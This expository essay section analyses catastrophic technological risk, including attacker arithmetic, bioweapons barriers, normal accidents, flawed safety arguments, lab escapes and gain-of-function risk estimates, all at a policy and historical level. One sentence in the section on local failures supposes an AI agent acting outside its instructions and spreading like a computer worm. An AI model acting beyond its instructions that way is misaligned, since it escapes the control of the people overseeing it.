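### The arithmetic of rare attackers

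Suppose N people are able to carry out an attack, and each independently has a probability p of doing so successfully in a given year. The chance P of at least one successful attack that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The same formula applies to the unilateralist's curse, where the harm comes from misjudgement rather than malice. When p is small, P is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), where Np is the average number of successful attacks a year. If a million people are capable and p is one in a million, Np is 1 and P is about 63 per cent. If the same people are ten times less likely to act, P falls to about 10 per cent.

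| Capable people | Yearly chance for each | Average attacks a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

p combines the chances that a person wants to attack, tries, evades the police and succeeds. Making any one of these chances ten times smaller lowers p by the same amount, but the danger still builds up over the years. In the case with an average of one attack a year, the police would have to stop 99 of every 100 attacks that would otherwise succeed to bring the yearly chance of a successful attack down to 1 per cent.

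A single attack might not come close to devastating civilization. If each attack killed a million people, it would take about 1,200 attacks to kill 15 per cent of the world's population, though the economy might collapse much sooner. Bostrom's argument about easy nukes therefore assumes that hundreds of people would each destroy a city. He finds this plausible, partly because the first attack would show everyone else what they could do. Attacks might then cluster, whereas the formula assumes they are independent.

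### Skill and the wish to destroy

If an attack requires years of training, the people able to carry it out differ from the general population. Someone who hopes to kill millions must first finish a degree and work beside colleagues who may notice something wrong. Most people who get that far also have a career to lose.

*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, an account of a Swiss initiative, reports that most participating researchers rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. One argument was that many of the tools had been available for years, yet there had been only one large-scale case of research-related misuse, a biological attack by post in the United States in 2001. That attack killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American government laboratory, but he died before he could stand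 trial. If that is right, the attack shows that the same person can have both the skill and the wish to do harm.

The forum essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* gives a different explanation for the small number of attacks. It argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the technology, but that technical limits have held them back. The historical record fits either explanation, because people who never had the means leave little evidence of how they would have used them.

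Training can screen out potential attackers only as long as an attack requires it. If anyone could use a dangerous technology, the people able to cause harm with it would be much closer to a random sample of the population, as Bostrom describes. So the objection about motive depends heavily on how much skill future weapons will need.

### Tacit knowledge

So far, developing biological weapons has taken a great deal of skill. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past weapons programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. Much depended on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people gain through practice and by working with those who already have it, and that they cannot fully write down. A programme also needed an organization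 in which specialists could learn from one another.

These obstacles held back small and large programmes alike, and secrecy made them worse, because people who must hide their work cannot share knowledge freely. Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) later concluded that such programmes rarely achieve the expected results, however much is spent on them. A summary of her views by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, adds that knowledge of civilian biology does not transfer easily to weapons. New tools, including AI, also create problems that take new expertise to solve.

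Since the 1980s, commentators have repeatedly predicted that some new tool would let amateurs make biological weapons. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) quotes a 2008 article's scenario of "practically anybody with an average IQ" creating new organisms in a garage. The paper lists the threat from amateur biologists among the myths it challenges.

This is good evidence against the claim that such weapons are already easy to make, but weaker evidence about the future, because engineers sometimes build a skill into a product so that users no longer need it. For example, people can now take photos with a phone without knowing the chemistry that early photographers had to master. Researchers have begun testing whether AI can similarly reduce the skill that novices need in biology.

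### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had ample resources and wanted to kill large numbers of people. In 1995 it released a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen. Its biological weapons programme failed, although Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts*, describes it as the most extensive yet discovered outside a government.

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led a study of the cult for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. His team interviewed and corresponded with the cult's former leaders. The second edition of *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) concentrated on the difficulties the cult had making chemical and biological weapons.

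Aum's failures with biological weapons support Ouagrham-Gormley's view that money and determination are not enough. But Bleek found that repeated failure did not dissuade the group, which counts against the idea that hardly anyone would use such weapons. Bostrom adds that Aum and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

A columnist quoted by CNAS (2011), the think tank that published the study, compared the study's findings to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless but "some chambers are loaded". The comparison fits if each group, or each new attempt by the same group, has its own chance of success, but it fits less well if they all fail for the same reason, such as being unable to acquire a particular skill.

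### Whether states are the greater danger

Governments have far more of the skill needed for a biological attack than cults or individuals. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled whether such an attack was more likely to come from the many actors with few resources or the few with great resources. An attacker in their model must complete a chain of independent steps. Weak actors usually fail at each step and powerful ones usually succeed, with the chance of success rising fairly steeply in between. The model assumes a great many weak actors and very few powerful ones.

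A hypothetical example shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose 10,000 amateurs each have a 10 per cent chance of completing any given step, ten state laboratories each have a 90 per cent chance, and all of them try. If there is one step, about 1,000 amateurs and nine laboratories succeed on average. With three steps, about ten amateurs and seven laboratories succeed. With six steps, about five laboratories succeed, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that any amateur does.

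*Who Should We Fear More* concludes that a powerful actor would be the likelier source of an attack, but that weaker actors can quickly overtake it as the number of steps an attack requires falls. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit. A tool that simplifies only the easy steps may therefore change little, but replacing scarce tacit knowledge could change a great deal.

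The model estimates who would probably be responsible if an attack happened, not how likely an attack is. A state able to make a weapon may have good reasons never to use it. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes a long history of state biological weapons programmes but reports no evidence that any tried to build a weapon that threatened humanity's existence. It warns that deterrence could create an incentive to build one in a less stable world. A government acting on that incentive would be closer to Bostrom's Type-2a, where powerful actors have reasons to cause devastation, than to Type-1.

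Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since argued that AI companies concentrate too much on a "lone wolf" with a virus. They say this leaves the threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined", in a passage that Al Mauroni quotes with approval in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. Bostrom's argument still holds as a warning about what might become possible, but it is a poor guide to who is most dangerous now.

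### Whether defence can keep up

New technology can help defenders as well as attackers. The *offence–defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that when both sides invest more, the extra investment often helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their model of software flaws shows how. Suppose a program contains N flaws. An attacker finds A of them and a defender independently finds and repairs D. The average number left for the attacker to use is

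A × (N − D) / N

If there are ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. The average rises to 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 0.9 when each finds nine and to zero when the defender finds all ten. When both sides make little effort, they mostly find different flaws, but a thorough defender eventually finds every flaw the attacker could use.

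This pattern holds only if the defender can cover every point of attack and full coverage of a point is enough to stop an attack there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the first condition, because interceptors can miss and get in each other's way. In a simple model without full coverage, doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the number that get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens and terrorism to future work, so their result does not show that defence will eventually win against the weapons Bostrom has in mind. Bostrom suggests that no protective technology may be possible against nuclear weapons.

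The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, citing death rates in conflict that show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* responds that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Death rates also depend on how often countries fight and what deters them. Nuclear weapons, for example, made attacks far more destructive, but nobody has used one in war since 1945.

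### Dual use

Most dangerous tools are *dual use*, meaning that they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Governments find it harder to keep these tools from attackers because other people need them too. Benjamin Trump (2020), in *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology*, notes that all technology is dual use to some extent. For instance, a question about how to break into a computer network could come from a criminal or from someone whose job is to protect it.

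Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call the resulting problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", since nearly every restriction on misuse also obstructs some legitimate use. They propose judging a restriction by multiplying two ratios:

(total harm from misuse ÷ total benefit from use) × (share of the harm prevented ÷ share of the benefit lost)

A result above 1 means that the restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it sacrifices, leaving aside the cost of running it.

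Societies usually deal with crime by punishing it afterwards, which interferes less with innocent people than restricting access to a capability beforehand. Anderljung and Hazell think that such restrictions become more reasonable when later measures would not be enough, when the possible harm is very large, and when the restriction can be narrow. The first two conditions apply to mass killing by people who do not care whether they survive, but whether a restriction can be narrow depends on the technology.

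Suppose a tool brings £10 billion of benefit a year, and each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that someone will use it to cause £100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is £100 billion a year, ten times the benefit. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected harm is only £1 billion, a tenth of the benefit. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to be sure which figure is right. A restriction that halved both the expected harm and the benefit would be worthwhile only if the higher estimate were right. A narrower one that halved the expected harm but removed only 1 per cent of the benefit would be worthwhile on either estimate.

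## Malfunction and the limits of safety estimates

A dangerous technology can fail in the hands of trained people who want it to work, even if attackers never get hold of it. Engineers usually treat such a failure as a fault to find and fix. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are bound to fail disastrously from time to time, however carefully people run them.

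### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to one reactor's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves on their pipes closed after a test two days earlier, and a maintenance tag hid one of the warning lights. With too little water to carry heat away, pressure rose in the reactor's own cooling circuit. A relief valve opened to let off steam, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds.

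The pressure then fell, but the relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel went out because the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water kept escaping, and emergency pumps came on to replace it. As the core ran dry, steam pushed water up into the tank that regulates the pressure. The operators saw the water level rising there and concluded that the reactor had too much water, which their training had taught them to fear, so they cut the emergency flow.

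More than a hundred alarms went off. After almost two and a half hours, a supervisor who had just arrived closed a second valve and stopped the leak. By the end of the accident about half the core had melted, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

None of these faults would have been serious alone. Perrow blamed two features of the plant. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to work out what is happening. A university is complex, but its loose coupling gives people time to correct mistakes. Engineers at a dam, which is tightly coupled, can usually see what is failing because its parts interact in simpler ways.

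Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. He thought extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity. He also thought the two features conflict, because complexity requires operators to improvise while tight coupling requires them to follow a drill. He concluded that societies should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

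The sociologist Andrew Hopkins disagreed with Perrow about Three Mile Island, concluding that better management could have prevented the accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut the emergency cooling flow. They realised their mistake after about twenty minutes, with the reactor at low power. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. Hopkins also complained that Perrow had given no way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes the theory hard to test.

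### Organizations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, studied organizations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. On American aircraft carriers, young crews with high turnover landed jets on a moving deck, often less than a minute apart. Officers normally gave the orders, but in a dangerous moment even the most junior sailor could stop a landing. Several people checked each step, and crews trained constantly.

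The navy also rewarded people for admitting mistakes. A seaman on the *Carl Vinson* once reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched for the tool, and praised the seaman at a ceremony the next day.

This research shows that complexity and speed do not make frequent accidents inevitable. But the Berkeley group chose organizations that had already succeeded, so it could not show how many others had followed the same practices and failed. Carrier crews also learned by repeating the same task thousands of times.

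### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the safety record of American nuclear weapons. The armed forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no weapon had ever gone off by accident, so Sagan expected the evidence to support the Berkeley researchers. But he found many near misses in the archives.

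In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which signaled pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

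In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near the Thule air base in Greenland. It had been circling to watch over the base's early-warning radar, in case the Soviet Union destroyed the radar in a surprise attack. Had the aircraft hit the radar, or had one of its bombs exploded, commanders might have lost contact with Thule, just as they expected to at the start of a war. The safeguard had created a new danger, as Perrow would have predicted. Bostrom notes that keeping armed bombers in the air made a retaliatory strike more certain but raised the risk of an accidental or unauthorized attack.

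Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that the armed forces often hid near misses or blamed individuals for them, which limited what anyone could learn. Defenders of the Berkeley view can answer that something stopped the sequence every time. But a few decades without an accidental explosion is too short a record to distinguish a yearly risk of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand.

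### Accidents without a broken part

The valve at Three Mile Island broke, but an accident can also happen when every part works as specified. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a matter of control. Designers, managers, regulators and software all help keep a system within its safety constraints, and an accident happens when their combined control is inadequate.

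NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared in December 1999, is one of her examples. Investigators think the jolt of the legs unfolding made the sensors signal a landing, and that the software then switched off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. Engineers knew the sensors could give false signals. The software met its written requirements, but these did not include ignoring such signals.

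Leveson's approach also explains why the operators at Three Mile Island did the wrong thing. The essential constraint was that water must cover the core, but the plant had no instrument that measured the water level there, so the operators had to infer it and got it wrong. Leveson thought that both Perrow and the Berkeley researchers confused reliability with safety, and that designers could often remove the dangerous complexity that Perrow took as given. To do so, designers must know which constraints matter, and they may not know this the first time anyone tries a technology.

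### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller told a small group of physicists at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might set the air on fire. The bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy they released might heat the surrounding air enough to continue the reaction. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton wrote in his memoir that the two men agreed the problem needed further experiments (cited in Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

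Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, he had been completely certain the reaction would not happen and had worried only that the bomb's initiator would not work. But as Wiescher and Langanke point out, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule out ignition.

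The year after Trinity, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report. A fire can spread through the air only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. They compared these rates at different temperatures, deliberately assuming that nitrogen was very reactive, and found that the losses were always larger. They still wanted more work done because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction with an accelerator built for the purpose and found it less likely than the report had assumed.

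The odds often quoted for the danger at Trinity come from a 1959 article in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Compton. By Horgan's account, Compton approved the test after putting the odds at slightly less than one in three million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses a figure of three in a million, about nine times higher. It notes that the 1946 report contains nothing from which anyone could derive such a number, and doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced it. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. The odds are therefore poor evidence of the real danger, or even of what the physicists believed.

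### Castle Bravo

The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but they underestimated the yield of a later bomb. Before the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, they predicted a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The bomb released 15 megatons, about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the share of lithium-6 at 40 per cent. The designers expected only the lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion, but fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, which produced more fuel for fusion. According to Bostrom, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

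Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* records that Rongelap, one of the Marshall Islands, became uninhabitable. Some of the world's best physicists made this mistake in a serious experiment, and they understood the stakes. Bostrom suggests humanity was lucky that they were wrong about Castle Bravo's yield and not about whether Trinity would ignite the air.

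### What counts as Type-0

Bostrom's Type-0 category covers hidden risks. A fatal mistake at Trinity would clearly have belonged in it only if well-coordinated governments with no race to win would also have trusted the calculation and run the test. Otherwise, the race would be at least partly to blame, as in his "Castle Bravissimo" story.

Each side's beliefs about the other therefore matter. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that German physicists could not rule out a runaway reaction either. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as writing that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the Earth becoming a glowing star.

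Bostrom's clearer example is a particle collider that unexpectedly turns the planet into strange matter. It is clearer because physicists build colliders out of curiosity and would presumably do so without a rival. He considers the danger negligible on current analysis. But if the disaster did happen, he thinks a hidden flaw in the analysis would be much more likely to be the explanation than extremely bad luck.

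### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. An expert who calculates a tiny risk has estimated P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters for a decision is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

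Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the overall chance of disaster. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

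| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |

One in 1,000 is probably an optimistic estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical research in which journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though they know that lives depend on getting them right.

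An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test, the theory was adequate, but the model left out a reaction. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

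Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, physicists argued that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One analysis put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion a year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

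The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. Correcting the flaw did not reveal a danger, which shows why the chance of disaster given a flaw matters so much, though that chance is also the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

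A safety estimate is more reliable when it rests on several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used three arguments in their 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva. They argued that such black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that the survival of very dense stars ruled out the remaining dangerous cases. Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach but still wanted more work on how likely the whole argument was to fail. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. No human argument is nearly reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

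The true risk could be lower than the estimate as well as higher, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion. A more serious objection is that the formula might prohibit everything, because nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world. A new experiment that creates extreme conditions is different, because people can describe how it might cause a disaster.

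Even then, someone has to supply rough numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large trials to draw on when they warned of danger before the fatal 1986 launch. Their judgement was imprecise, but NASA could not decide to launch without some view of the risk.

### How a local failure could become global

Most technologies cannot destroy the world in one test, but a local failure can spread if the technology copies itself. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread between computers much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of them. A microbe that escaped from a laboratory could spread in a similar way, and so might an AI agent acting outside its instructions.

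Distant systems can fail at the same time if they share a component. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights in many countries. A failure does more harm when people can no longer manage without the technology that failed. The sudden end of a programme to cool the planet would be an extreme case.

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, combines shared components and dependence. He suggests that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. No single invention has to be dangerous. If a system needs all of its N parts, and part i fails with probability F_i independently of the rest, the chance that the system fails is

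1 − (1 − F_1) × (1 − F_2) × … × (1 − F_N)

A farm that needs 50 services, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, has about a 40 per cent chance of losing at least one. Farmers once needed a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could borrow from neighbours when something went wrong. Many now rely on satellites, microchips and remote servers, which can fail for all these farmers at once.

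Collapse would require three further conditions. People must be unable to return to simpler technology, perhaps because they have scrapped the old machines and forgotten how to use them. Failures must be rare enough that systems can grow beyond anyone's ability to repair them. Failures must also either trigger one another or share a cause. Car makers discovered a shared cause in 2011, when the Japanese tsunami closed a factory that made a pigment for metallic paint. They had used several paint suppliers to protect themselves, but every supplier bought the pigment from that factory.

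Manheim expects companies to spend too little on preventing such failures. A company can lose no more than its own business, so it has no financial reason to insure everyone else against wider damage. Moderate spending may even increase the danger, because it prevents the small failures that would reveal a weakness while the system is still simple.

He also says he would be proved wrong if new technology favoured robustness, societies became rich enough to afford generous backups, or engineers got better at finding hidden weaknesses. Designers have already made computer networks resilient. His examples show that shared failures are common, but car makers and airlines recovered from theirs. None of the cases meets all three of his conditions, and he does not think the risk is critical yet.

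### Learning from failure

Most technologies have become safer because people learned from their failures. In 1954, two Comet airliners broke up in flight, killing everyone on board. Investigators repeatedly pressurized a Comet's fuselage in a water tank until the metal cracked, and manufacturers used the findings to build stronger aircraft. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share reports of mistakes.

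In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued from such cases that societies discover what is safe largely by trial and error, and that refusing to allow a trial until someone proves it harmless also prevents them from learning. The argument is strong when a failure is local, investigators can find the cause, and people can try again. Weapons designers learned from Castle Bravo how lithium-7 behaves, though the test harmed the people of Rongelap. But trial and error could not have corrected a mistake in 1945 about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because nobody would have survived it.

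## Accidents, attacks and self-spreading organisms in biotechnology

A microbe can keep multiplying after it leaves the laboratory, so even a tiny release can do enormous harm. If each infected person infects two others, on average five days later, one case leads to about a thousand new cases after 50 days and about a million after 100. The outbreak dies out if health officials can get the average number of people each case infects below one.

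Many outbreaks also end by chance, because some infected people pass the disease to nobody. In one simple model, an outbreak that starts with a single case dies out this way with probability 1/R, where R is the average number of people each case infects. If R is 2, half of such outbreaks die out and the rest keep growing unless someone intervenes.

### Documented escapes

The last person to die of smallpox caught it in Birmingham, England, about ten months after the last natural case. Janet Parker, a medical photographer, worked one floor above a university laboratory that studied the virus. She fell ill in August 1978 and died a month later. Her mother caught the disease and survived. Health workers vaccinated hundreds of people, and the outbreak ended. Official investigators thought the virus had reached Parker through a duct, but a court later acquitted the university of breaking safety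 law, and nobody has established how she caught it.

SARS, a coronavirus disease, killed almost 800 people before health authorities contained it in July 2003. Laboratory workers then caught the virus in Singapore in September 2003 and in Taiwan that December, but infected nobody else. In Beijing in 2004, infections at a national virology institute spread to relatives and a nurse. Nine people fell ill, and the mother of one researcher died.

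The influenza of 1977 may be the closest example of a global epidemic caused by a research accident. The virus closely resembled strains from the early 1950s, as a virus stored in a freezer would. Many virologists suspect a laboratory escape or a badly prepared vaccine trial, though nobody has proved either.

Most accidents stay within the laboratory. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* states that American laboratories reported 639 releases to the authorities between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else. In 2004 and 2005 a supplier mistakenly sent thousands of laboratories test kits containing the influenza strain that caused the 1957 pandemic. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* found no infections among German workers, but the study included too few people to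 show that the risk was low everywhere.

### The origin of COVID-19

Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. Many of the earliest known patients lived near or had visited the Huanan market in Wuhan, where traders sold live wild animals. Researchers found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible animals in the same parts of the market. But nobody has found an infected animal there, and a research institute in Wuhan studied related coronaviruses. No public evidence shows that the institute had the virus, or a close ancestor, before the outbreak.

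In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that most of the available evidence on the origin of COVID-19 favoured spread from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the records the group requested. The CIA had said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely.

The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly one-eightieth of the number that would meet Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. The SARS infections already show that coronaviruses can escape from laboratories, so the case for safer laboratories doesn't depend on resolving the dispute over the pandemic's origin.

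### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

In 2011 news emerged that Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. This is *gain-of-function research*, which in this debate means giving a pathogen new properties that could make it more dangerous. Supporters hope such research will help them learn how viruses might evolve and prepare vaccines. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, noted that 22 virologists wanted to extend the work to H7N9, another bird flu, and that no international rules governed the decision.

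The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger in 2014. Their calculation multiplies three numbers:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of an infection × chance that it spreads worldwide × deaths in the pandemic

American records showed about two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that each infection had a 5 to 60 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. Together, these figures give each laboratory a yearly chance of about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of starting one. They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The top figure corresponds to a virus that infects about a third of humanity and kills 60 per cent of those infected, roughly the recorded death rate among people known to have caught H5N1.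 A strain that spread easily might be much less deadly.

Fouchier started from the same infection data but argued that the special precautions in his laboratory made a pandemic far less likely. He calculated that one would occur every 33 billion years.

| Estimate | Yearly chance of a pandemic | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, lowest inputs | 0.01% | 2 million | 200 |
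| Lipsitch and Inglesby, highest inputs | 0.1% | 1.4 billion | 1.4 million |
| Fouchier's chance, with their highest death toll | 1 in 33 billion | 1.4 billion | 0.04 |

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that quotes both estimates from a summary by Daniel Rozell, gives 2,000 deaths as the low end of the first estimate. That figure multiplies 2 million deaths by the higher probability, 0.1 per cent. The lower probability gives 200 deaths.

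The two sides disagree mainly about the chances of infection and spread. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average record of many laboratories, while Fouchier lowered his estimate to account for measures such as sealed animal enclosures, vaccinated staff and quarantine after an exposure. Safeguards would have to cut the risk by a factor of about 3.3 million to bring even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest probability down to his. Six or seven safeguards would be enough if each stopped nine out of ten accidents and they all failed independently. But one careless worker or one mislabelled sample can defeat several safeguards at once. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discovered that its staff had sent out a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. The recipients had no reason to handle it as a dangerous strain.

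If Fouchier's safety argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the true risk in that case is the lowest that Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated, then the formula from Ord and colleagues gives an overall chance of a pandemic of about one in 10 million a year. That is about 3,300 times his figure. Fouchier may well have been right that his laboratory was safer than average, but his estimate is far too precise for the evidence behind it.

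A third estimate came from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that the US government hired to assess the risks. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the yearly chance of a pandemic from accidents in all such American research at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. If ten American laboratories did this work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would imply about 0.1 to 1 per cent, which is 10 to 50 times as high. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, so *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles Gryphon's figure to include it. The paper then multiplies by four, assuming that three-quarters of the research happens outside the United States, and reaches 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year worldwide.

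In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), two members of the firm, called for basic research on laboratory safety. Better records could narrow the estimates, but they would not show whether the work is worth the risk. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments written after the Nazi medical trials. They read it as allowing research that endangers human life only if the benefits outweigh the risk and there is no safer way to obtain those benefits.

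### The treaty against biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine. This makes cheating hard to detect, and the treaty has no inspectors. Negotiators worked on an inspection system for years until the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching violators.

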